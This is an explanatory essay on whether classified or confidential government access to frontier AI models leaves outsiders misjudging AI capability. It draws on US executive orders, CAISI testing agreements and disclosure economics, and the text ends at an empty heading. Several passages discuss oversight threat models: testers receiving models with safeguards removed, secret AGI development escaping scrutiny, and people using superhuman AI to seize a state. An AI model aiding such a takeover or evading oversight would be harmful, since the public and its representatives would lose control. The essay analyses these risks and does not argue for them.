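# Does Classified Government Access to Frontier AI Hide How Capable It Is?

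## What the question is, and who gets to see which models

Governments, especially the US government, now get some of the most capable AI models before the public does or with fewer safeguards, and they keep some of what they learn secret. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Current frontier models can work on a software project for days, help with laboratory science and find exploitable flaws in other people's code. The question is whether secrecy around government access leaves the public, legislators and outside researchers with a wrong idea of how capable and how risky the best models are.

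That idea matters to lawmakers, safety researchers and the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, sets out a choice between keeping the testing of AI models voluntary and requiring tests of some models before release. A senator who believes that the models on sale are the best there are will weigh that choice differently from one who believes that much stronger models exist out of public view. Safety researchers mostly run experiments on models they can rent or download, so their results will miss any danger that appears only in a stronger model. Public debate relies on people's experience with whichever chatbots they happen to have tried.

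### Three frontiers

"The best AI" is ambiguous because different people have access to different models. The *public frontier* consists of the most capable models that anyone can buy or download. The *restricted frontier* consists of the most capable models open only to governments and selected partners. The *internal frontier* consists of the most capable models that a developer has in-house and has not released to anyone.

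Anthropic's models in November 2026 illustrate all three. Anyone with a paid subscription can use Claude Fable 5.2, described on Anthropic's product page of the same name. Claude Mythos 5.2 is open only to organisations that apply and pass vetting, mostly for work in cybersecurity or biomedicine. In its launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic described the two as "the same underlying model". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a close reading of the release's technical report, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise found that the models differ only in their safeguards, which are looser in Mythos.

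Anthropic had a stronger model internally than the ones it had released. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, highlighted an unreleased "Model 4" in a report by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models and had spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data. Model 4 finished training in September or October 2026. It scored 178.6 on Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, against 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone could buy, and 172.5 for the restricted Mythos 5.1. The public model outscored the restricted one. Anthropic restricts Mythos because of the help it would give a hacker or a bioweapons maker if nothing blocked it, not because it is the strongest model overall.

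Models also move from one frontier to the next, sometimes quickly. METR (2026) dated its observations of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, and Anthropic released the model 47 days later, on 9 November. METR judged it "a substantial step above" its public predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. So for at least those 47 days, an outsider who thought Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's best model substantially underestimated what the company had for such tasks. METR, a private nonprofit, was among the few who knew about the stronger model, so early access is not limited to governments.

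### A newer model, or the same one with fewer safeguards

A government's AI system can do more than the public's in two ways. It can be a newer model that the developer has not yet put on sale, or it can be the same model with fewer safeguards. Safeguards here are the refusal training, filters and rerouting that stop a released model from doing some of what it can do.

Fable 5.2's safeguards change what an outsider can measure. Filters check each query, and when they flag one about hacking, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. For flagged biology queries, the replacement is Opus 5. A researcher testing how well Fable 5.2 breaks into a test network may therefore be measuring Opus 4.8 for part of the experiment. The filters barely matter on other subjects. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reported 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. For its two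 hacking benchmarks, it gave no figure for Fable with the safeguards on and put the Mythos scores (76.3% and 89.6%) in Fable's column. Readers can thus learn from Anthropic roughly how well the unguarded model hacks, but they can't check this without passing the vetting.

A newer model may be better at nearly everything, but the government's advantage from having it early ends the day it goes on sale. The gap from missing safeguards remains after the release. It affects only a few fields, but they are the ones security agencies care about most.

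US government testers get both early access and looser safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, had completed more than 40 evaluations. Some covered unreleased models, and developers "frequently" supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting for Mythos 5.2 also get looser safeguards. Only a handful of organisations could use a model of this class at first, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and Anthropic released a public version with safeguards less than three months later.

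### Who has access on the government side

Four bodies come up again and again:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence for the United States and secures its classified systems.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests commercial models and serves as the companies' main contact in the US government.
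- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates the agencies that work on it.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's AI testing body.

Government access to frontier models often varies by agency and by model. CISA, the US agency that defends civilian networks, got full access to Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, only in about the second week of June 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). That same week, Anthropic put a guarded model of the same class on general sale. In September, Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with any model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The exclusion seems to have been short,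 since Mowshowitz lists a section on UK AISI's testing in the technical report for Mythos 5.2.

Between August 2024 and August 2026, the purpose of US government access to frontier models widened from testing them to using them. Pre-release access began modestly in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum giving the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. That November the institute set up a taskforce with the NSA, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies. By May 2026 the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI that month that allow for tests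 in classified environments. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the House Republican Policy Committee summed up as an "early look" for the government at certain powerful models. Three days later he told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. By August the White House had a voluntary framework in place with developers. The NSA, which has a leading part in the framework, wants access to "all" models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

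### Classified, confidential, or just unpublished

Much of what people call secret in this area is confidential or unpublished rather than classified. Information is classified when an authorised official has marked it as damaging to national security if released. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may read it, and leaking it can be a crime. Information is confidential, in the commercial sense used here, when somebody has promised not to share it, usually in a contract. (The US government also calls its lowest level of classification "Confidential".) Unpublished information has simply not been released, though no rule forbids it.

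President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for both government classification and commercial confidentiality. It tells the NSA and other agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking skills of AI models. The same section provides for "confidentiality" and "nondisclosure requirements" for the models that companies hand over. The test and its pass mark are therefore classified, while the model being tested is a company's product covered by something like a non-disclosure agreement.

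The details of the August framework mostly belong under the second heading. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, wrote that many of them "remain confidential", a weaker word than "classified". Other information seems simply not to have been published. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the 2024 agreements made no provision for telling the public about test results. Under the order, officials and developers also choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the strongest hacking models before general release. Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), complained that there are no public criteria for choosing them. It is hard to tell from outside whether officials are withholding such criteria or have never written any.

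Some evidence about AI capabilities is kept secret without any government involvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which directly affects how capable the next models will be. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Declassifying every US government test would not make that evidence public.

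Whether information is classified, confidential under a contract, or just unpublished matters mostly because it affects how the information could be released. A government can declassify a test result or clear a few outsiders to read it. A company can waive a confidentiality clause, and a legislature can sometimes override one. Someone may only need to ask for unpublished material.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

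The worry about classified access is usually that the government has better AI models, we can't see them, and so we misjudge how capable AI is. These are three separate claims, and each can be true without the others.

**Governments hold more capable systems than the public does.** The relevant evidence is mostly when an agency received a model, when the public could buy it, and which safeguards the agency's copy lacked. A stronger claim, that a government has secretly built a better model of its own, would need other evidence, such as unexplained purchases of chips and electricity or the disappearance of well-known researchers from public work. Late access, such as CISA's in June, counts against the claim that governments are ahead. So does the fact that companies have more advanced internal models, which they share with governments only when they choose to. An NSA official who wants access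 to "all" models presumably does not have it yet. It also matters whether an agency may use a model or only test it. An agency that tests a model for two weeks learns what it can do but can't keep using it afterward.

The claim that **outsiders cannot see what governments hold** depends on what testers publish, what the law requires developers and agencies to disclose, and what members of Congress can read in closed settings. It also depends on whether outsiders can learn the same things another way. For Mythos 5.2 they partly can, since they can test its public twin on most subjects and read the developer's own scores on the rest. The claim is strongest for an unreleased model in a classified test, because outsiders may not even know the model exists.

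**Outsiders therefore misjudge how capable and risky the best AI is.** This is a claim about beliefs, so establishing it requires comparing what outsiders believed at some date with what later turned out to be true, or running experiments and surveys on how people reason about capabilities they can't observe. Documents about access can't establish it. Outsiders could either underestimate or overestimate the best AI. People who know that a spy agency has a secret model may well imagine something far better than what the agency has.

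One case from 2026 comes close to the comparison that the third claim calls for, although the secrecy was Anthropic's and not a government's. In a report published in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was more hesitant in a private version, where it put its central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it could still leave a reader with too low a number in mind.

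In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In METR's view, someone who had only the public version would have been about right on the present danger, but perhaps wrong on whether the models had crossed that threshold.

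Outsiders may also judge frontier capability well even when a government holds a better model that they cannot examine. If they know roughly how large the government's lead is, they can allow for it. Anyone who knew that testers tend to get Anthropic's models some weeks before release could have guessed in October 2026 that something better than Fable 5.1 existed, and reasonably estimated how much better from the pace of earlier releases. This works only if the lead is fairly regular and somebody outside knows its usual size.

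## How secrecy could mislead outsiders: the arguments

Spelled out in full, the argument that classified access misleads outsiders has four premises:

1. Some officials have access to a more capable system than the public has.
2. Outsiders can't find out what that system can do.
3. The difference is large enough to change a decision, such as whether to require tests before release.
4. Outsiders don't allow for the difference. They take the best model they can see for the best there is.

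If all four hold, outsiders underestimate how capable the best AI is. Theory is most useful for working out the size of the difference and what outsiders can infer about AI they can't see.

### How much a lead is worth

Suppose an ability that a single number can measure, such as the length of the software tasks a model can finish, doubles every d months, and the public gets each model L months after the government does. If the public level starts at A and reaches A × 2^(t/d) in month t, the government's level that month is A × 2^((t+L)/d), because the government already has what the public will have L months later. Dividing the government's level by the public's gives 2^(L/d), so the ratio depends only on the lead L and the doubling time d.

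| Lead | Ratio if ability doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every 8 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 8 | 2.8 |

Both doubling times are assumed for the arithmetic, not measured. If task length doubles every four months, a two-month lead means that the government's model can do a ten-hour task when the best public model can do one of about seven hours, so outsiders' estimates would need only a modest correction. With a one-year lead, the government's model can do a 64-hour task when the best public model can do an eight-hour one, and anyone who planned around the public model would be badly wrong.

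The rows for three and nine months come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. That is the company's lead over the public. A government that gets the model partway through that period has a shorter lead.

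By the same formula, an outsider who believes the lead is G months when it is really L is off by a factor of 2^((L−G)/d). Guessing two months when the truth is three gives an error of a factor of 1.2, while guessing zero when the truth is twelve gives a factor of eight. Secrecy therefore misleads people mostly when the lead is long or unpredictable.

The formula assumes smooth growth, but some abilities appear suddenly. If last month's model can't break into a well-defended network and this month's can, then a one-month lead separates a safe model from an unsafe one, and a ratio of 1.2 is meaningless. The formula also has no term for safeguards, so it leaves out the gap that remains after release when an agency's copy lacks the public version's filters.

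The lead may also grow if a developer uses its hidden model to speed up its own research. If ability doubled every three months inside the company and every four months outside, the ratio between them would double each year. This concern applies much less to an agency that only tests models, since it isn't building the next one.

### What outsiders can infer from silence

Economists have argued that secrets about quality shouldn't last. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may label the box or leave it blank but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude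 that a blank box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the label, the seller does best to label every box exactly.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a version of this for a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misstate them. The salesman never chooses a report that makes the product look worse than full disclosure would, so the buyer's estimate is never too low. Since a rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average, none can be too high either. The salesman's report therefore conceals nothing that matters to the buyer.

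Applied to AI, the argument oddly implies that a company should publish nearly everything. The company wants customers to think its unreleased model is strong and regulators to think the model is safe. If it stays silent, customers should infer that the model is weak, and regulators that it is dangerous.

The conditions are demanding, though. Disclosure has to be free, truthful and easy to check, and the buyer has to know that the seller knows the facts. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Jin, Luca and Martin tested a simple game of this kind in the laboratory and reported in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015) that even there people were not suspicious enough of silence.

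The condition that matters most for classified access is that the seller is free to speak. Suppose a law bans labels on apple boxes. The box is then blank whether it holds 90 apples or three, so the buyer learns nothing from a blank box. If every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the buyer's best guess is 50, the same as before seeing the box. An official who is forbidden to publish a test result is in the same position, so it is a mistake to conclude from the official's silence either that the result must be terrifying or that there was nothing to report.

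Silence becomes informative again if the rule is selective. If testers published dull results and classified alarming ones, silence after a test would point to an alarming result, but only for outsiders who knew the test had taken place. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) analyses the equivalent problem for investors, who can't tell whether a quiet manager has bad news or no news. In its model, managers disclose only some of what they know, because silence could also mean they have no news.

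A classified test of an unannounced model is an extreme case of that problem. The White House framework adds to the problem because, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it is unclear which models the framework covers. When a company says nothing about its next model, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it is under an obligation, has chosen to keep quiet, or has no such model.

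Even an agency that was free to publish might not want to. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue in *Silence is Safest* that saying nothing can be the safest choice for someone who is unsure what the audience wants to hear. An agency with a striking result about an AI model has several audiences, since some members of Congress might respond with funding and others with restrictions, and foreign governments will read whatever it publishes.

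### Errors in both directions

If silence is such weak evidence, outsiders must rely on what they already believed about the government's lead, which could as easily be too high as too low. When the real lead is short, assuming a long one can cause a much larger error than assuming none. Suppose the true lead is one month and ability doubles every four months. Someone who assumes no lead underestimates the government's model by a factor of 1.2, while someone who assumes a one-year lead overestimates it by a factor of 2^(11/4), or about 6.7.

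Officials would have trouble correcting the overestimate. They would deny having a much more capable secret model whether or not they had one, so their denial would be weak evidence, and they couldn't release the files containing stronger evidence. Secrecy also holds back reassuring results. If a classified test showed that a widely feared model was useless for some kind of attack, outsiders would go on fearing it.

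People can also be suspicious of the testing itself. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the White House framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the allegation that the framework could be a cover for manipulation and corruption. The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The lawsuit shows that some people who can't see how officials test AI won't assume the process is harmless, but it isn't evidence of corruption or of a hidden model.

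### The case against secret knowledge

Kokotajlo's argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the company that first builds one to keep it secret for months because it fears a public backlash, competitors and a shutdown. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. Company leaders and a few executive branch officials would decide which of those people's warnings to take seriously. He expects the company to tell the White House early, partly to protect itself, because a president who already knows the secret would see a whistleblower as a traitor.

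Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome of secrecy is that the small group with access to the AI believes a dangerous system is safe, because too few people check it and those few have reasons to be optimistic. If the system is safe, the same group would have unprecedented power. He estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the safety case, the developer's argument that its system is not dangerous.

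One reply is that outside experts can check a system under a confidentiality agreement without the public knowing anything. METR, for example, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and reached conclusions that differed from the company's. But one team provides far less scrutiny than thousands of researchers would.

Kokotajlo himself used to believe another reply, that announcing milestones makes rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. His argument seems more convincing about China than about other American companies, which presumably don't spy on each other as well as a state does. He says he is not confident in it.

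Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) assumes that companies will use the most advanced systems in-house before anyone else has them. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, and companies may put weaker safeguards on the copies their own staff use. Among other remedies, the paper proposes that companies tell the government more. That would help with the risk of accidents, since someone with the power to intervene would know about the system. It would not improve the public's estimate of AI capability, and if officials classified what they heard, the information would be harder to get than before.

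METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds the objection that a company developing a dangerous model in secret puts people at risk without their knowledge or consent. A defender of government access could answer that citizens consent to many risks through their representatives, and that officials who see the model early are acting on citizens' behalf. This answer holds only to the extent that the representatives can find out what the officials learn.

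Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, that a few senior people in an AI project or a government could get exclusive use of superhuman abilities in planning, persuasion, weapons development and hacking, and use them to take over a state. In Forethought's summary, the most likely plotters are AI project leaders, heads of state and military officials. The scenario requires systems that beat top human experts in those fields and plotters who are free to use them. An agency with only testing access does not have that freedom.

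Publishing test scores wouldn't remove this danger either, because outsiders could know exactly how capable the system was and still have no way to resist whoever controlled it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend giving several parties access to frontier systems and buying the AI for critical government systems from more than one supplier. But underestimating the system does make a coup easier, because people won't organise against an ability they don't believe exists.

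### The case for secrecy

The simplest argument for restricting a model is that defenders need time. When a model can find flaws in widely used software, the software's makers can patch those flaws if they get the model some weeks before attackers do. OpenAI limited a release in June 2026 at the Trump administration's request, and the stated reason was cybersecurity, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

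This is a good reason to hold back the model and the details of unpatched flaws until the patches are out. It's a much weaker reason to hide that the model exists or roughly how good it is. Anthropic published hacking scores for Mythos 5.2 while keeping the model itself restricted, and an attacker can't do much with a percentage. (The score does tell an attacker that such a model is possible, which might encourage some to build or steal one.)

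Secrecy also keeps useful information from adversaries, since a detailed report on which steps of an intrusion or a bioweapon a model helps with would show them where to use it. If the test questions are published, developers may end up training their models on them, and a high score would then be weak evidence of capability. Testers can avoid both problems by releasing scores and conclusions without the questions or the dangerous detail.

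Kokotajlo goes further and argues that the leaders of a secret project will exaggerate what adversaries would learn from openness. His example is the wartime atomic bomb project, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That example fits a rival state with a good intelligence service better than a criminal gang or a terrorist cell, which may learn something from a published report. He partly allows for this by proposing to tell the public what the systems can do while keeping the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, away from terrorists.

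The argument that secrecy encourages candour is the hardest to answer. Companies will show testers their models without safeguards and their embarrassing failures more readily if competitors never read the results. Even the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which criticises how little outsiders know, acknowledges that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. The private version of Anthropic's risk report was indeed franker about the research speed-up than the public version, but fewer people could read it.

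A legislature could demand the information without officials promising secrecy in return, but a regulator has to know what exists before it can demand the right things. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this problem as circular, because oversight depends on information that only oversight could compel. Confidential, voluntary access is one way to get that initial information, which seems a fair point in its favour.

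However, a company can be frank about its model under a framework that anyone can read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big developers have read the White House framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Keeping the rules unpublished gives large companies a head start over small ones and doesn't obviously protect trade secrets.

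### Company secrecy and state secrecy

Most of the arguments against secrecy concern companies. Apollo sets government projects aside in a footnote, and METR objects to secrecy at AI labs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) counts officials among the outsiders, arguing that policymakers can't assess the risks of the models companies use in-house.

Some of this also applies to states, since fewer people check a secret system whoever owns it, but the pressures that end secrecy are different. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public release. They saw pressure towards release from sales revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting about results. An intelligence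 agency doesn't sell models, and its staff can go to prison for leaking. A secret that an agency fully controls could therefore last much longer than a company's.

For now, though, these agencies mostly get their models from companies that want to sell them. Commercial pressure leads the companies to release models they had kept secret, which also ends the government's lead unless officials delay the release or have built their own model.

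Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, come closest to an argument about state secrecy itself. They look at AI in diplomacy, intelligence and war, where states don't want to reveal how they use it and suppliers have contracts and reputations to protect. As a result, they write, "the most consequential deployments are the least visible". They warn that several ministries or allies may rely on the same model and share its faults, and that classification makes this hard for anyone to discover.

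They also screened nearly 80,000 publication records and found 12 papers in the direct literature on evaluating AI for foreign policy. That count covers only open research, and governments may have done a good deal of classified testing. It is therefore evidence of how little outsiders know, not of whether the systems are good or bad. Many of Pozniak and Sania's questions are also about how a government uses a model, which could be an ordinary commercial one. Someone could be quite wrong about that use and still be right about how capable the best AI is.

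Whether classified access is to blame for a misjudgment depends on what outsiders would have known without it. A developer's unreleased model would be hidden from them even if no government had seen it. Government access leaves outsiders knowing less when officials delay a release, when a nondisclosure term stops a company from publishing what it otherwise would have, or when an agency replaces a tester who would have reported openly. An agency may also learn something from a copy of a model without safeguards and keep the finding secret. That leaves the public no worse informed, but it widens the gap between what officials and voters know.

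Delay is the most plausible of these arguments so far. In July 2026, CNBC's sources said the administration had begun to decide who could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). If the sources are right, the government is responsible for part of the public's wait since then, and the companies for the rest.

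## What US orders and agreements give the government, and what they keep secret

President Trump's orders and the companies' agreements determine how far officials can delay a release or withhold what they learn from it. The main texts are an executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity, a presidential memorandum of 5 June on AI in defence and intelligence, the agreements between developers and CAISI, and a seven-page framework that the White House finished at the end of July and refuses to publish.

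### The secret test and the voluntary handover

In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build a secret test of how well AI models hack and to design a voluntary scheme for getting early access to the models that do best on it.

Section 3(a) covers the test, a "classified benchmarking process" that also sets the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models reach that level, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon. The order doesn't otherwise define the term. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its own model did. Only hacking ability counts toward that level, so the order would not cover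 a model that could help someone build a bioweapon but was poor at breaking into computers.

The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasted the classified US threshold with the EU's AI Act, which has public criteria for sorting AI by risk. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* carried a complaint from Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, that a developer can't see or contest the benchmark and can decline the program but not the label.

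Koopman is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test like anyone else. But the agency must get an unreleased model from its developer before testing it, so labeling one also depends on the developer's cooperation. The order also attaches no duty to the label.

Under Section 3(b), which is voluntary, a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. The government's access comes with confidentiality, security and nondisclosure terms, which seem meant mainly to protect the company's model from careless or disloyal officials. The order does not forbid a developer to announce that it has handed over a model or to publish its own test scores. Any such ban would have to come from the framework or a separate contract.

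Section 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system this way in any case, since the order cites no statute that allows one. But 3(c) doesn't limit the government's other powers, and on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. Two weeks later, the Foundation for American Innovation's blog post *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same case at length.

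This dispute affects any estimate of what the government has seen. If a developer feels free to refuse access, officials may know no more about its next model than the public does, but a developer that fears export controls probably won't refuse.

### Thirty days before what?

Under the order, the government's access of up to 30 days comes before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service reads the clause this way in its briefing for Congress. News reports, including Breaking Defense's and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, often describe the 30 days as a period before public release instead.

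The government gets a covered model first, then the trusted partners, then everyone else, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March, gives it to the partners on 31 March and puts it on sale on 30 May, it has complied with the 30-day clause, but the government is 90 days ahead of the public. For an ability that doubles every four months, a 90-day lead means a ratio of about 1.7 between the government's model and the public's, compared with 1.2 for a 30-day lead. The lead can also be much shorter. Because the 30 days are a maximum, a developer can give the government the model only a week before the partners, and the public may get it just a few days after them.

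An earlier draft set the window at 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, a few hours before a planned signing ceremony, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because labs could now take part without delaying their releases. He seems right about the government's own window, if a developer spends those weeks finishing the product anyway. But the partners' turn could hold up a public release for longer.

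### A memorandum about catching up

Trump's memorandum of 5 June suggests that most officials had less capable AI than the public, whereas the worry about classified access assumes that they have more capable AI. Section 4(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change how they buy AI so that they can quickly adopt the best models from several vendors. The stated aim is "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce. The memorandum doesn't specify who is ahead, but buying commercial models faster can close the gap only if the public has the better ones. It also blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption.

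This is good evidence about the typical analyst or officer in June 2026, but weak evidence about a small NSA team that might have had an unreleased model then.

Other clauses could eventually give agencies more capable models than the public has. Section 2(b) lets them customise commercial models, or develop their own, where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Section 4(b) calls for a plan that includes high-security computing centres for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", and section 4(f) calls for exchanges through which agencies share models and data. If an agency trained a commercial model further on secret data, its copy could do things that the public version can't. These clauses are permissions and plans, so they don't show that any such model exists.

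Section 2(c) requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If updates need approval, an agency could end up running an older version than the one on the company's website.

Section 3(d) puts part of the policy in a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due within 90 days, by 3 September. Section 5(f) calls for the NSA, the Director of National Intelligence and others to produce standard methods of testing AI "at appropriate classification levels", with publication "where appropriate".

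The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a response to "surging demand" for AI in the national security agencies. The privacy group EPIC replied in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. EPIC's objection is about how agencies use AI, and they could misuse an ordinary commercial model just as they could a secret one.

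### What CAISI gets from developers

CAISI's agreements with developers are in some ways broader than the order. They cover national-security risks in general and let CAISI study models both before and after release. NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Its announcement summarises the agreements without reproducing them, and mentions no 30-day limit.

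Developers often reduce or remove the safeguards on these models, so a CAISI tester who asks for a working exploit learns whether the model can write one, not just whether it refuses.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. This lets specialists ask questions that are themselves secret, for instance about weapons, and a result that would reveal such a question probably has to stay secret too. Outsiders could therefore be unable to see these results even if anyone could buy access to the model.

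NIST says one aim of the agreements is a clear understanding "in government" of AI capabilities, but it doesn't mention the public's understanding. CAISI has published some of its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials told CAISI to pause public reports while agencies carry out the June order. The article relies on unnamed sources cited by *The Wall Street Journal*.

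### What is known of the August framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the three companies had jointly asked to keep running A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a model) during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. On 4 August officials went through the finished text with a small group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework.

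Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which cites people briefed on that meeting. They said a covered model must be closed-source (the developer doesn't let others download it), have "state-of-the-art" capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. "National security risks" sounds broader than hacking, so the framework may cover models that the NSA's test would miss, but the phrase could also be a loose description of the NSA's threshold.

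The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Nolan noted that this exempts the Chinese releases that worry US officials most. The exclusion does little harm to public knowledge of AI, because outside researchers can test open models themselves.

During the review, the models are kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models". It isn't clear whose employees this means. Nolan took them to be the developer's staff, in which case a company couldn't freely use its new model in-house while officials examined it. But Axios may just as well have meant government staff, because the order calls for insider-risk protections on the government's access. If the limits apply to officials, a few of them get access to the model during the review and the rest of the national security workforce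 has to wait.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This keeps the government's lead over the public fairly short, unless the trusted partners have the model to themselves for a long time. It also means officials don't see much of the most advanced AI that companies use internally. A company may use a model in-house for months before preparing it for sale, and reviewers might first see it only a few weeks before release.

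The White House decided to give details of its AI framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry feared firms left out of the briefing wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Officials told companies that the text would stay private and also told them about a public event to promote it.

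### The attempts to obtain it

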